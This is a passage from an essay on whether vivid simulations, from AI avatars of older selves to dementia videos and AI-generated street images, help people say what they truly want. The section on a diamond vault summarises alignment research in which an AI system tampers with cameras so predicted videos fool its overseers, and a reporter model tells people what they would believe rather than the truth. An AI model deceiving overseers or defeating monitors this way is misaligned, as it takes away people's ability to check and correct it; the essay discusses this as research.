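Researchers can measure stability more quickly by asking the question again a few weeks later without the simulation. They need a comparison group, since people often change their minds without any help, as a few did in the trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. If more avatar users change back than people in the comparison group, the effect of the vividness may have worn off, but they may also have forgotten useful facts. A short quiz on those facts at the second session would help separate these explanations. A stable answer is only moderate evidence of a considered preference, because people may remember what they said and want to be consistent.

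A good answer should also respond to quantities that matter. If the woman cares about free time, medicine should become less attractive to her when the description changes from 50 hours of work a week to 70. Researchers could give each version to a different group and compare the results. Some evidence suggests that vividness makes people less sensitive to quantities. In *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (2004), Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. People who saw the pandas represented as dots offered considerably more for four, but the number made little difference to people who saw cute pictures.

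If a simulated future had the same effect, users might react strongly to a tired face in a hospital corridor but hardly notice whether it stood for one night shift a month or ten. Failing to respond to the number would be a warning sign, although a user may have a good reason, such as being unable to tolerate any night work. Users who do respond to the number may just be reacting to it, so passing this test doesn't show that they have given each consideration the right weight.

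Researchers can easily test knowledge by asking users, before and after the simulation, how long medical training takes, what junior doctors earn and how many leave. They must check the answers against real statistics, since users may be repeating what the avatar made up. If users know no more than before, it is much less likely that new facts changed their minds. They might still have noticed something about themselves, such as how little they care about salary, which a factual quiz would miss. Even when knowledge improves, that may not be why the preference changed. The woman could learn the correct salary and still choose medicine because of the porch and the morning coffee.

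Later regret is difficult to interpret, although it seems to measure what users ultimately care about. The research on immune neglect found that people tend to make peace with their choices, so two groups could report equally little regret even if one had chosen badly. The simulation can also affect regret directly. A woman who became a doctor after a pleasant conversation with a simulation of herself as an engineer has a vivid picture of the life she gave up, and on a bad day she might regret her choice more than someone who never had that conversation. People may also regret a sensible decision that turned out badly through bad luck. Researchers would learn more by showing people, a year later, exactly how the simulation was made and asking whether they would still want it to have influenced them.

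### Plain and vivid versions of the same facts

Researchers can also present the same facts in different ways and see whether people make the same choices. If a film and a page of text lead to similar choices, vividness probably didn't produce them. If the choices differ, the comparison measures the effect of the presentation, but it can't show which group chose better. Similar choices could also mean that people ignored both versions, so researchers should check that changing the facts changes what people choose.

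The simplest design that does both has four groups. In this invented example, researchers give each person one of four descriptions at random, then ask them to choose between options A and B. The table shows the percentage who choose A.

| | Brief facts | Fuller facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 55% |
| Vivid simulation | 52% | 67% |

The fuller facts add 15 points in either format, from 40% to 55% in plain text and from 52% to 67% in the simulation. Vividness adds 12 with either set of facts. A developer who compared only the brief text with the full simulation would see A rise from 40% to 67% and might credit the simulation with all 27 points, although a longer leaflet could have produced 15 of them.

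The future-self trials seldom allow this calculation. In the trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the avatar groups had more content, a more vivid presentation and more time than the comparison group. The experiment with investment customers came closer because researchers could estimate what an aged picture added to the same text, but they did not vary the facts.

Real results may not divide so neatly between facts and vividness. Suppose 75% of the last group had chosen A. Fuller facts would then add 15 points in plain text but 23 in the simulation, perhaps because people took in more of what they saw. Vividness would add 12 points when the facts were brief and 20 when they were fuller. There would be no single correct way to divide the total increase of 35 points, since 8 of them appear only when people get both the fuller facts and the simulation.

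Such an experiment also has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point effect of vividness, researchers would need about 130 people in each group, or 520 altogether. To detect the extra 8 points, they would need more than 1,000 in each group. The trials by Albrecht and colleagues and by Poonsiriwong and colleagues were far smaller.

Keeping the facts the same is difficult because a text can mention a clinic without describing it, whereas a film has to show how big it is, how busy it is and whether anyone is smiling. Viewers may reasonably take these details as facts about the job. The researchers should therefore ask people in all four groups what they now believe about working hours, colleagues and pay. If the people who saw the film expect shorter hours than the others do, they have picked up an extra belief about the job from it, and part of the 12 points is due to that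 belief.

The averages can also hide shifts in opposite directions. A gain of 12 points could mean that vividness led 12 people in every hundred to choose A, or that it led 20 to choose A and 8 to abandon it. To learn more, the researchers could record what people preferred beforehand and whether they had any experience of either option.

### Could vividness be a kind of information?

A defender of simulations could reply that the 12 points are not necessarily an error. Some facts are hard to convey in plain words. The woman can read that a ward is noisy at night, but she will understand this better after hearing the alarms. Plain text also has a bias, because it conveys numerical facts such as a salary well but may lead people to neglect boredom or companionship. People who read only the text might choose badly because they have not grasped what the words describe.

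This is a good objection to treating every effect of vividness as bias, and the original research on availability gives it some support. Tversky and Kahneman found that people generally could think of examples more easily when things were more common, although relying on that ease led to systematic errors. This makes sense when people's examples come from their own lives, where they usually meet common things more often than rare ones. A generated example comes to mind easily because a program has just produced it, so that ease gives much less reason to trust it.

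Researchers can test whether a simulation conveys what an experience feels like. They could ask hospital doctors to rate their tiredness at the end of a night shift, then ask other people to predict the average rating after either reading a description of the shift or watching a film of it. Suppose the doctors' average is 7 out of 10. If readers predict 4 and viewers predict 6.5, viewers have learned something from the film that readers did not learn from the text. If viewers predict 9, the film has made the shift seem more tiring than it is. The researchers should also ask about pleasant feelings, since a film could be accurate about the tiredness but wrong about the satisfaction of helping a patient.

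Each option would need the same check. A simulation could convey the doctor's night shift perfectly and still bias the choice if the engineer's working day appeared only as a paragraph of text. A recording of a real ward has an advantage over a generated one because it contains the alarms that doctors hear. A model may make the alarms louder or quieter than real ones, and a user who has never worked in a hospital couldn't tell.

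## Do virtual places, product previews and medical videos help people say what they want?

Economists, market researchers and doctors used simulated futures to find out what people want long before people could chat with AI versions of their older selves. An economist might want to know how much a nature reserve is worth to the public, and a doctor might want to know which treatment a patient would choose if she developed dementia. In principle, neither needs a particular answer, whereas the savings experiments counted only more saving as a success. Some of these researchers also checked the quality of the answers by testing whether people were consistent, knew the facts or later did what they had predicted.

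Most of the simulations in these studies contained no AI-generated content. Researchers built virtual coastlines and showrooms by hand and filmed real patients. Only the more recent studies of streets and parks used AI-generated pictures, and those studies include the fewest checks.

### Flying over a coastline

A choice experiment might ask whether someone would pay £10 a year to add 19 hectares to a nature reserve. Most people have little idea what 19 hectares looks like, so they may use a rule of thumb, such as treating any loss as serious. Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, thought such rules might help to explain why people usually want much more money to give something up than they would pay to gain the same amount of it. Standard economic theory can't easily explain so large a gap.

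The researchers tested the idea with a real planning question at Holme, on the Norfolk coast in England, where sea defences determine how much of the land is freshwater nature reserve, farmland or mudflat that floods at high tide. Each of 288 students made 16 choices between leaving the coast as it was and changing it. Every change altered the areas of reserve and mudflat and added between £1 and £30 a year to water bills.

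All the students first saw the same maps and photographs. One group then saw the areas in each option as numbers of hectares, another watched a flight over a three-dimensional computer model of the coast, and a third got both. The researchers call the flight virtual reality, but it followed a fixed path and was shown on an ordinary computer screen. The table shows how much a hectare of reserve was worth to the students per year, judging by their choices.

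| Presentation | A hectare gained | A hectare lost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | £0.22 | £0.93 | £0.71 |
| Flight | £0.15 | £0.49 | £0.35 |
| Both | £0.14 | £0.53 | £0.39 |

The flight roughly halved the gap, which was statistically significant. Nearly all of the change came from how the students valued losses, and the small difference for gains could easily be due to chance. Some of the options shrank the reserve from 93 hectares to 43. At a constant value per hectare, that loss would be worth about £47 a year to a student who saw numbers and £25 to one who saw the flight. A council relying on the first figure could justify spending much more on a sea wall.

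The flight also made choices more consistent. Bateman and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats part of each choice as random error. The variance of this error was 1.94 with numbers, 1.46 with the flight and 1.20 with both. A student who prefers one option to another by one unit on the model's scale would choose it about 76% of the time with numbers, 80% with the flight and 82% with both. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that surveys should show people the picture and the numbers together.

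The students also valued larger changes in the reserve more than smaller ones. This is reassuring because, in the experiment on donations for pandas, cute pictures made people almost ignore the number of animals.

However, answers can be consistent and still be wrong. Bateman and colleagues suggest that a loss which sounds large in hectares may look less substantial from the air, and that the aerial impression is closer to the truth. But a camera high above the marsh could also make fifty hectares look smaller than they would feel to someone who walks there every week. The lower error is evidence against the idea that students couldn't see the changes, because they would then have chosen more randomly, but it doesn't show which value is right. The researchers also never offered anyone money for a lost hectare, so they had to infer the value of a loss from choices in which the water bill always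 rose.

It would help to ask people who had lived through such a change, or to give the students the same choices again a month later, but Bateman and colleagues did neither. They do mention a study by Judith Hibbard and colleagues in which the task had a correct answer. People had to pick the best health insurance plan from a table of satisfaction ratings. They picked an inferior plan 45% of the time, and adding visual information to the table reduced this to 16%. Stephen Fiore and colleagues reported in 2009 that people formed more accurate beliefs about the risk of forest fires when they saw the forest in three dimensions. These results are better grounds for using pictures than a smaller gap between gains and losses, because some people may have good reasons for that gap.

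The students disliked the mudflats, valuing each extra hectare at about minus 4p a year, even though mudflats are rich in wildlife. Bateman and colleagues comment that most people either don't know about the creatures living there or don't care about them. A virtual flight over the mudflats shows only the mud, so it would not help a researcher find out which explanation is right.

### Shopping in a market that doesn't exist yet

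Environmental economists can seldom check whether people would pay what they said they would, because places like coastlines aren't usually for sale. Companies can compare people's stated intentions with actual sales once a product is launched. *Information Acceleration* (Urban, Hauser and colleagues, 1995) describes a method for forecasting sales of products so new that customers have little to compare them with.

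A shopper sits at a computer and learns what the future market will be like. She can then look around a virtual showroom, watch advertisements, read magazine articles and hear from other customers, in whatever order she likes. After each of these, she rates her chance of buying the product from 0 to 100.

People's stated chances of buying a product don't translate directly into sales, so researchers take other shoppers through the same process for a product that is already available. If those shoppers' answers imply sales of 110,000 and the company really sold 100,000, the researchers scale down the forecast for the new product in the same proportion. This also corrects for any enthusiasm the presentation creates, as long as it affects both products equally. The researchers separately estimate how many people will hear about the new product.

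Urban and colleagues first checked whether a simulated source of information worked like a real one. They recruited 177 people who had recently bought sporty cars and were considering a two-seater. Some walked around a real car and talked to a salesperson. Others saw the car on a computer, with a video of the same salesperson. The two groups gave similar chances of buying, although the same measure showed a difference between a Buick and a Mazda. A second test replaced a medical technician with a video and again found no significant difference in whether doctors would buy a blood analyser, but it involved only 37 medical practices. Doctors who talked to a real technician rated that conversation as more influential.

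These tests show that an on-screen showroom can replace a real one, at least for a visit of under four minutes, but they don't show that visitors to either one knew what they would buy. To test that, Urban and colleagues compared a 1992 forecast for a new camera with its sales from August 1993 onwards.

Until May 1994, the forecast missed actual monthly sales by an average of 27%. After that, the average error was 106%. This was partly because the company spent 30% more on advertising than it had planned and charged 30% to 50% more for the camera. When the researchers put the actual advertising, price and distribution into their model, the error fell to 5% for the first period but was still 72% for the second.

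The larger problem was a critical article in Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests products. The simulation had included a much more favorable magazine review. The company later showed 42 people one review or the other, and those who read the real one said they were only about a quarter as likely as the others to visit a shop to look at the camera. Cutting all the later forecasts by about 42% reduced the error to 11%, but Urban and colleagues could calculate this cut only after seeing the sales.

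The 27% is therefore the fairest measure of the forecast, because the 5% depends on information that nobody had in 1992. Urban and colleagues think the forecast was accurate enough to decide whether to launch the camera. That seems reasonable for the first nine months, though they were testing their own method on one camera. Still, they compared their forecast with later behaviour, which most of the future-self trials did not attempt. The comparison only tests totals, however, and a total can be right even when many individual predictions are wrong, if the errors cancel out. It also doesn't measure whether buyers were glad they had bought the camera.

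The failure after May 1994 is at least as informative. The shoppers' answers may have been sensible if the camera had got a good review. The MIT future-self tools have the same weakness when they show a successful doctor to someone who might not succeed. Urban and colleagues suggest testing several versions of the review in advance, and a career tool could similarly show several versions of each career.

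In the 1990s, one application of the method cost between $100,000 and $750,000, mostly because realistic materials took so much work to make. Only companies planning to invest at least $100 million had used it. AI models can now produce an advertisement or a showroom quickly and much more cheaply, but developers still need to compare the generated showroom with a real one and wait for the sales figures.

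### A two-minute film of dementia

People with advanced dementia usually can't say which treatments they want, so doctors ask them earlier, when patients have to imagine the illness from a description. In Harvard Gazette's *Video can help patients make end of life decisions* (2009), the physician Angelo Volandes says that such decisions can be abstract, but "the video makes it real".

Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues tested this claim in *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (2009). They recruited 200 patients aged 65 or over at clinics in Boston and read all of them a description of advanced dementia, which explained that people with the condition can't communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. The researchers randomly chose 94 of the patients to watch a two-minute film as well. According to NEJM Clinician, it showed an 80-year-old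 woman with the disease who doesn't respond when people try to talk to her, is pushed in a wheelchair and is fed puréed food.

The patients then chose what their own care should aim for if they developed the disease. Life-prolonging care meant every suitable treatment, including resuscitation and intensive care. Limited care included hospital care and antibiotics but not resuscitation. Comfort care meant treatment only to relieve symptoms.

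Among patients who only heard the description, 64% chose comfort care, 19% limited care and 14% life-prolonging care. Among those who also saw the film, the figures were 86%, 9% and 4%. Patients also answered five true-or-false questions, such as whether the disease is curable. The film group got 4.5 right on average, and the description-only group got 3.8.

Six weeks later, 29% of the description group had changed their minds, but only 6% of the film group. Some of this difference would be expected even if people answered at random, because most of the film group wanted comfort care. Random answers in the same proportions would match the earlier ones about 75% of the time in the film group and about 47% in the description group. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.79 for the film group and 0.35 for the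 description group, so the film group's answers were more stable even after correcting for chance.

This is the best evidence so far that a vivid presentation can help people say what they want, because viewers both knew more and gave more stable answers. It is also evidence against the idea that the film caused only a brief emotional reaction.

There are still reasons for doubt. The soundtrack repeated the spoken description, so the film group heard the facts twice, and the repetition alone may have improved their scores. A fairer comparison group would also have heard the description twice. The researchers looked for factors associated with choosing comfort care but did not consider knowledge scores, so we don't know whether patients who understood the disease equally well still chose differently after the film. Volandes, who shot and edited the film, also made all the follow-up calls,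 and he knew which group each patient was in.

Another result makes it less clear what people learned from the film. People were more likely to choose comfort care if they had more education, better health or greater health literacy (the ability to understand medical information), were white, or had seen the film. The researchers also checked whether people had known someone with advanced dementia, but found no link with choosing comfort care. If the film worked by showing what the disease is like, one would expect people who had seen it for themselves to lean towards comfort care too. Perhaps they did, but too slightly for a study of 200 people to detect. They may also have seen things that the two-minute film left out.

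### The same direction every time

Researchers later tested similar videos for other illnesses. The table includes a trial with brain cancer patients, reported in *Shared decision-making interventions in neuro-oncology practice*, and one with heart failure patients, reported in *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*. The heart failure patients who saw the video also received a checklist.

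| Illness | Patients | Choice | Description only | With video | Knowledge scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced dementia | 200 | Comfort care | 64% | 86% | 3.8 and 4.5 |
| Brain cancer | 50 | Comfort care | 22% | 91% | 4.6 and 5.3 |
| Advanced heart failure | 246 | No resuscitation | 35% | 68% | 3.0 and 4.1 |

Every video improved knowledge and led more people to choose less aggressive treatment. This may be because spoken descriptions leave patients too hopeful about what treatment can do, and a realistic video usually corrects that. But videos that make illness or treatment look especially grim would produce the same pattern.

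The brain cancer trial had by far the largest effect, a difference of 69 percentage points, alongside a gain of only 0.7 points on the quiz. The facts in the quiz probably don't account for all of that difference, although the patients may have learned other things from the film. *Advance Care Planning in Patients with Primary Malignant Brain Tumors* criticises the trial because it was small and the assessors knew which group each patient was in. It also notes that the trial left the effects on quality of life and on the care patients received unclear.

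Another way to test these answers is to see whether the relatives who may one day have to decide for a patient would make the same choice. Volandes, Mitchell and colleagues tried this with the dementia film. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* reports that all 8 patients and their relatives agreed after the film, compared with 1 pair in 6 after the description alone. The study was tiny, and every patient who saw the film chose comfort care, so relatives could have agreed simply because they preferred comfort care themselves, without understanding what the particular patient wanted.

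A larger trial, reported in *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia*, followed 302 pairs of nursing home residents with advanced dementia and their relatives. Hanson and colleagues offered half of the pairs an 18-minute video and a structured meeting with the care team. After three months, the relatives in this group rated communication with staff slightly higher, but were no more likely to share the clinicians' goals. By nine months, or the resident's death, 88% felt that they agreed with the clinicians, compared with 71% in the other group. The meeting may well have contributed more to this than the video did.

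### Who chooses the footage?

Kolbe, Nelson and colleagues (2022) discuss a related case, in which doctors use video calls to show a patient's body to the relatives who must decide for the patient. They accept that relatives may need to see the patient to make an informed decision. But images of bodies stir strong emotions, and the person holding the camera decides what to include. A doctor could use real images to push the family either way, by holding the camera on the breathing tube if they want treatment to stop or waiting until the patient's eyes open if they want it to continue.

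Volandes and colleagues acknowledge that films can favour a particular perspective, and that they used only one film of one white woman. Ten doctors who specialised in dementia care reviewed its design and content. The researchers predicted that the film would lead more people to choose comfort care, and they made the share choosing it their main outcome. This doesn't mean they wanted to push patients towards comfort care, but the trial would have counted as a disappointment if better-informed patients had asked for more treatment. In that respect, it is more like the savings experiments than it first appears.

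The team later took more elaborate precautions. According to Commonwealth Fund's *Using Videos to Help Patients Plan End-of-Life Care*, as many as 50 experts review the videos for each condition, and a single video can take more than a year. Volandes says the team tries to make them "as neutral as possible" and avoids graphic images where it can. That seems sensible, particularly since some people worry that footage of medical procedures could shock viewers without medical training (*Lifting Shadows off the End-of-Life Care*, 2016). But leaving out graphic images also affects patients' answers. Resuscitation can break ribs, and a film that avoids showing this may make it look gentler than it is.

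Experts can catch false statements in a script, but they may not notice if they all share the same view of which treatment is best. None of these trials compared two honest films of the same illness. Researchers could film the woman at lunch, as Volandes did, and on an afternoon when she seems to enjoy some music, then show each film to half the participants with the same narration. If 86% chose comfort care after one film and 65% after the other, the choice of footage would matter about as much as having a film at all. If the figures were close, the objection would be much weaker.

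The film could also make focalism worse, because it draws attention to what the woman has lost and away from the rest of her life. The spoken description lists the same losses, so it has the same problem. Neither can show patients how the woman feels, which may be what they most want to know.

### Streets and parks made by AI

Medical films show real patients, but when city planners use an image model, the street it shows may never have existed in that form. Rachit Dubey and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI-generated images of American streets without cars increased support for sustainable transport policies. People may never have pictured a street without traffic before, and liked it once they did. Or it may be that almost any street looks better in an attractive picture, which needn't show where deliveries go or how a disabled resident gets home.

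To tell these explanations apart, researchers could add equally vivid pictures of the policy's disadvantages and then ask people what downsides they expect. They could also compare support among people who saw the images with support in a town that had already removed the cars.

*WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) gave residents more control by letting them ask for the pictures. At a workshop in Montréal, 14 residents worked in small groups with architects or planners and AI specialists. They wrote roughly 440 descriptions of parks, squares and streets, and the image model Stable Diffusion XL produced four pictures for each. Participants found this more engaging than an ordinary consultation, and one said it felt like everyone was brainstorming together.

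The model often failed to draw what people meant. When one group asked for wheelchair-friendly benches, it scattered wheelchairs around the scene. It seldom adjusted the slope of a ramp or the space beside a bench, which would matter to wheelchair users. French speakers got better pictures when they wrote in English. A planner who relied on these images alone would get a poor idea of what residents needed, and would do better to keep the written requests as well.

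The pictures also changed what people asked for. Sometimes a picture included a wooden bench that nobody had requested, and participants then added "wooden bench" to their next description. Mushkani and colleagues see this as a way to broaden people's imagination, and it may be. The residents may have discovered that they like wood, or they may have asked for it only because they had just seen it. Researchers could test this by showing some groups wooden benches and others metal ones. If each group asked for the material it had seen, the requests would reflect the pictures more than the residents' own preferences.

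The researchers also interviewed six planning professionals, one of whom worried that "an infinity of images can create expectations too high". A picture can show a waterfront park without showing the budget or the zoning rules. Mushkani and colleagues labelled their images as conceptual and suggest adding hints about what is feasible, but they did not measure whether such labels lower expectations. Their study was exploratory and did not test whether participants' choices were consistent, informed or lasting.

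A larger project in Montréal better shows how much planners can learn from people's reactions to generated pictures. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes LIVS, a collection of judgements that Mushkani and 30 community organisations developed over two years. It contains 37,710 comparisons between pairs of AI-generated pictures of public spaces, based on six criteria drawn from 634 ideas the communities proposed. Mushkani then used Direct Preference Optimization to retrain the image model so that it was more likely to produce the kind of picture people had preferred.

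Residents later compared pictures from the original and retrained models. They preferred the retrained model in 700 of 2,100 judgements and the original in 300, but the most common answer, given in the other 1,100, was neither. If Mushkani had counted only the decided answers, he could have reported that 70% favoured the retrained model, which would have hidden how often residents chose neither. Forcing people to choose would have hidden this too, and the figure would have been about 60% if the undecided had split evenly.

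Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, argues that planners should treat a neutral answer as information. It may mean that a picture doesn't show enough to judge, say, whether a square would feel safe at night. It could also come from someone who was bored or found the two pictures too alike, so planners would need to ask why. In related work with photographs of real streets, residents agreed more about some visible qualities than about whether a street was inclusive. Mushkani says that LIVS is not evidence of public support for a design, and the LIVS results support that caution.

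The 2,100 judgements can't show whether residents would say the same a month later, or whether they would like the finished place. Cities can rebuild a street within a few years, so they could find out much sooner than anyone can check a thirty-year career forecast. They could show residents generated pictures of the planned street and ask how much they expect to like it, then ask the same people how much they like the real one after walking down it for a winter.

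## What can a simulation not show about an outcome?

Residents can check a generated picture of a street against the finished street, because they will see, hear or feel most of what they want from it. People also want things they will never perceive. The woman choosing between medicine and engineering wants her patients to recover after she has lost track of them, though her own life would feel the same whether they did or not. No simulation of that life, however vivid, would show her what became of them.

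People who look at a picture of her patients' recovery can easily judge the experience of looking at it when they mean to judge the recovery itself.

### Berkeley's unseen tree

The philosopher George Berkeley believed that trees and houses exist only in minds that perceive them. In a dialogue he published in 1713, a character called Hylas claims that nothing is easier than to conceive of a tree that nobody perceives. His opponent, Philonous, answers that Hylas is conceiving of the tree himself, so it is in his mind, and Hylas concedes.

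In "Imagination and the Self", an essay in *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams argues that Hylas gave in too soon. Suppose someone tells a story about a green tree on a deserted island, with flowers on one side, which no one has ever seen or will see. The story makes sense, but it would not if the teller said that he saw the tree in the distance, walked round it and glimpsed the flowers, and that nobody ever saw it. The original story still makes sense if the teller pictures the tree, because his looking is not part of what he imagines.

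Williams compares this to the theatre, where a murderer can enter "unobserved" in front of a full house. In a film, the camera can float up a castle tower when nobody in the story is there. So a developer can, in principle, depict an outcome that nobody perceives.

A picture shows its subject from a particular viewpoint. Williams thinks that people who visualise vividly can slip from one task into another without noticing. Someone describing a tree that nobody sees might mention a cactus "to the right", although the imagined scene has no viewer. Williams offers no experiments to support this, but it fits the evidence that directing people's attention can change what they choose. If a user trying to decide whether a forest should exist sees it from a pleasant clearing, the easiest question for her to answer is whether she likes the view.

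A conversation with a simulated older self is more limited than a film, which can at least show places the user never goes. The older self is a character in the story, so it can plausibly describe only what that character would know.

### Same view, different outcome

Suppose the woman could have either of two marriages. In one, her husband is faithful for thirty years. In the other, he is just as kind at home but has a long affair, which he hides perfectly. A simulation of her own experience would leave out the affair. It would show the same breakfasts and holidays in both cases, and her older self would call both marriages happy.

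A developer could add a scene in the other woman's flat, but the user would then feel the shock of finding out, which never happens in this marriage. She might reject the marriage because the scene was painful to watch, without considering how much she minds a deception she never discovers. Some philosophers would say there is nothing to mind, since only experiences can make a life better or worse. She may agree, but showing her only her own experiences presupposes that view.

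Robert Nozick challenged that view in 1974 with the experience machine, an imagined device that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. A simulation of this future could show a contented novelist at her desk but leave out that she hasn't written a novel, or show the tank and electrodes but leave out how good her life feels. Both pictures would be accurate, but people would probably be much more willing to plug in after seeing the novelist.

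Their refusal may partly reflect a dislike of change. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half preferred to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, but roughly half were willing to give up a familiar life for one they had heard nothing about, which is hard to explain if they cared only about experiences.

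Economists use the term existence value for what people would give to keep something in existence, apart from any use they will make of it. Suppose a donor wants to protect a species of beetle in a sealed cave that nobody will ever enter. A simulation of that future would have to light the cave to show a beetle at all. A close-up would not show whether the species was safe, because a beetle looks the same whether it is the last one or has five thousand others nearby.

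The donor might also give more for a beautiful beetle than for an ugly one, though no one will look at either. That needn't be a mistake. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. But a donor who has just seen a striking photograph may be responding to it without considering whether she agrees with Moore.

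The user also can't experience what happens after her death. If she wants her savings to pay for her granddaughter's education, her older self can't report how that turned out. A film could show the graduation, but not that she will never enjoy it. The philosopher Moritz Schlick claimed that he could imagine watching his own funeral, and concluded that life after death was at least logically possible. Williams suspects that Schlick had only visualised the funeral, without himself there watching it. Someone who watches the graduation film could make a similar mistake and count the pleasure she feels now as something the money will buy her. She may still want to give the money, as people who leave money in their wills evidently do.

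### The diamond in the vault

AI researchers have studied a version of this problem in which a machine chooses actions by how their predicted results look. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault with machinery so complicated that its owner needs an AI system to operate it and protect a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and generates a video of what the camera would record. People rate these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose video would be rated highly.

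Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the predicted video would look right even though the diamond was gone. Searching for good videos makes this more likely. Suppose that out of 1,000 possible sequences, only 50 produce a perfect video, of which 20 protect the diamond and 30 tamper with the camera. Only 3% of sequences involve tampering, but someone who picked one of the perfect videos at random would lose the diamond three times in five. A career tool that generated many possible lives and showed the user the most attractive would have a similar weakness, because some lives look better than they are.

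Extra cameras might catch some of the tampering, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a more capable system might find ways to defeat them all. They would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They argue that the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. They therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on simple cases where they were confident of the right answer.

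This training could produce a reporter that translates the predictor's information into plain language, or one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both would give the same answers in every case that people understand and differ only when the video fools people, which is when the owner most needs the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it. A reporter that imitates a human viewer would give the same answers in both.

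The vault is a deliberately simplified thought experiment, but it helps show what a simulated older self lacks. The predictor has information about the diamond that better questions or a better reporter might reveal. The language model behind the woman's older self has no information about whether her husband was faithful, so better questions won't help her find out. If she asks, it will make up an answer, probably a reassuring one, since its designers asked for positive memories.

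### Experiences that change the person

Some outcomes are hard to show because they involve experiences unlike any the person has had. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering the reader a single chance to become a vampire. His followers, who are already vampires, say that accepting is an easy choice, but it is hard to know how much their enthusiasm should count for someone who isn't one.

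According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like in a way nothing else could and also changes them personally, for instance by replacing their core preferences. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Poonsiriwong and colleagues similarly describe the decisions that concern them as choices that can reshape someone's identity.

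Paul argues that such experiences are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, in which people weigh the value of each possible result by its probability. A woman deciding whether to have a child may know the chances of various events, but she can't put a value on parenthood if that value depends on what it is like for her. Even if she could, having the child might change what she values.

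Could a simulation show someone what parenthood is like? Several philosophers think that people can learn at least part of this in advance. Meena Krishnamurthy points to similar experiences, such as babysitting or raising a cat. Nathaniel Sharadin suggests starting with known features of parenthood, such as lost sleep and lack of money, which many people have experienced separately. Amy Kind argues that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining babysitting, so someone with a good enough imagination could start with babysitting and work up to parenthood.

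Nomy Arpaly blames our poor imaginations, which leave out details we could have worked out. Few people have considered, for example, that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. A simulation seems well suited to supplying such details, provided its developers get them from real parents. It would be less useful to someone who needs to know how it feels to love a particular child.

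Elizabeth Harman gives the example of people who have helped bring up a much younger sibling. Paul replies that if they learned what parenthood is like, looking after the sibling was their transformative experience, and having a child of their own would not be. This reply makes Paul's claim hard to refute, because she can treat any successful preparation as an exception. It also means that a simulation good enough to teach someone what parenthood is like would itself be transformative, so they would have to decide whether to use it without knowing what it would be like or how it would change them.

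Existing simulators are nowhere near that good. In Western Australia, Sally Brinkman and colleagues tested a school programme that gave teenage girls dolls that cry and need feeding, to discourage early pregnancy. They reported in 2016 that 8% of girls from schools with the programme had given birth by the age of 20, compared with 4% of those from schools without it. Perhaps the dolls poorly conveyed how much a baby disrupts sleep, or the girls enjoyed the attention.

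Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, according to the John Templeton Foundation. They want to know whether parents feel they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned otherwise. They could extend the study by giving some parents a simulation before the birth. If those parents felt just as strongly as the others that only experience could have taught them what they learned, that would count against the simulation, though people can be wrong about what they have learned.

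A different reply to Paul is that people can choose sensibly without knowing what an experience is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what it's like. It would be reasonable to look. Rachel McKinnon considers people thinking about gender transition, some of whom are in such distress that they have good reason to transition without knowing exactly what life will be like afterwards.

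Paul objects that a personal choice is authentic only if people assign the values themselves rather than take them from others' testimony. This seems too demanding. In the speed-dating experiment, one other woman's rating was a better guide than a photograph and profile, and using it didn't require sharing her tastes. Sarah Moss raises the more practical problem of knowing whose testimony applies. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't simply assume her own chance is one in two.

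Changing preferences are harder to handle. Suppose a woman now values a life with a child at 3 and one without at 7. If she had a child, she would come to value that life at 9, but otherwise her tastes would stay the same. Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the weighted values of a person's present and future selves. If her present self has weight w and her future self has weight 1 − w, the life with a child is worth 3w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 6w, and the life without is worth 7. By this measure, she should have a child if w is below one third.

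Paul objects that this treats the woman's future self like another person whose interests she has to balance against her own. It also requires both selves' numbers to share a scale, and it's not clear that a 9 from a devoted mother means the same as a 9 from the woman today. A simulation can't solve either problem. It gives her no reason to choose one weight over another, and any 9 it suggested would come from the enthusiasm of a character that a program invented.

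### What if the older self is glad?

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad later. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a movie. She concluded that she should work because she could tell she would be glad the next day if she did. That seems sensible. Harman also considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but that is a bad reason to conceive at fourteen.

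If the girl waited until her twenties, she would love the child she had then and be glad she had waited. The same reasoning supports both choices, so she can't use it to decide between them. Likewise, if a tool shows the woman as a contented doctor and as a contented engineer, she can't use that contentment to choose between the careers.

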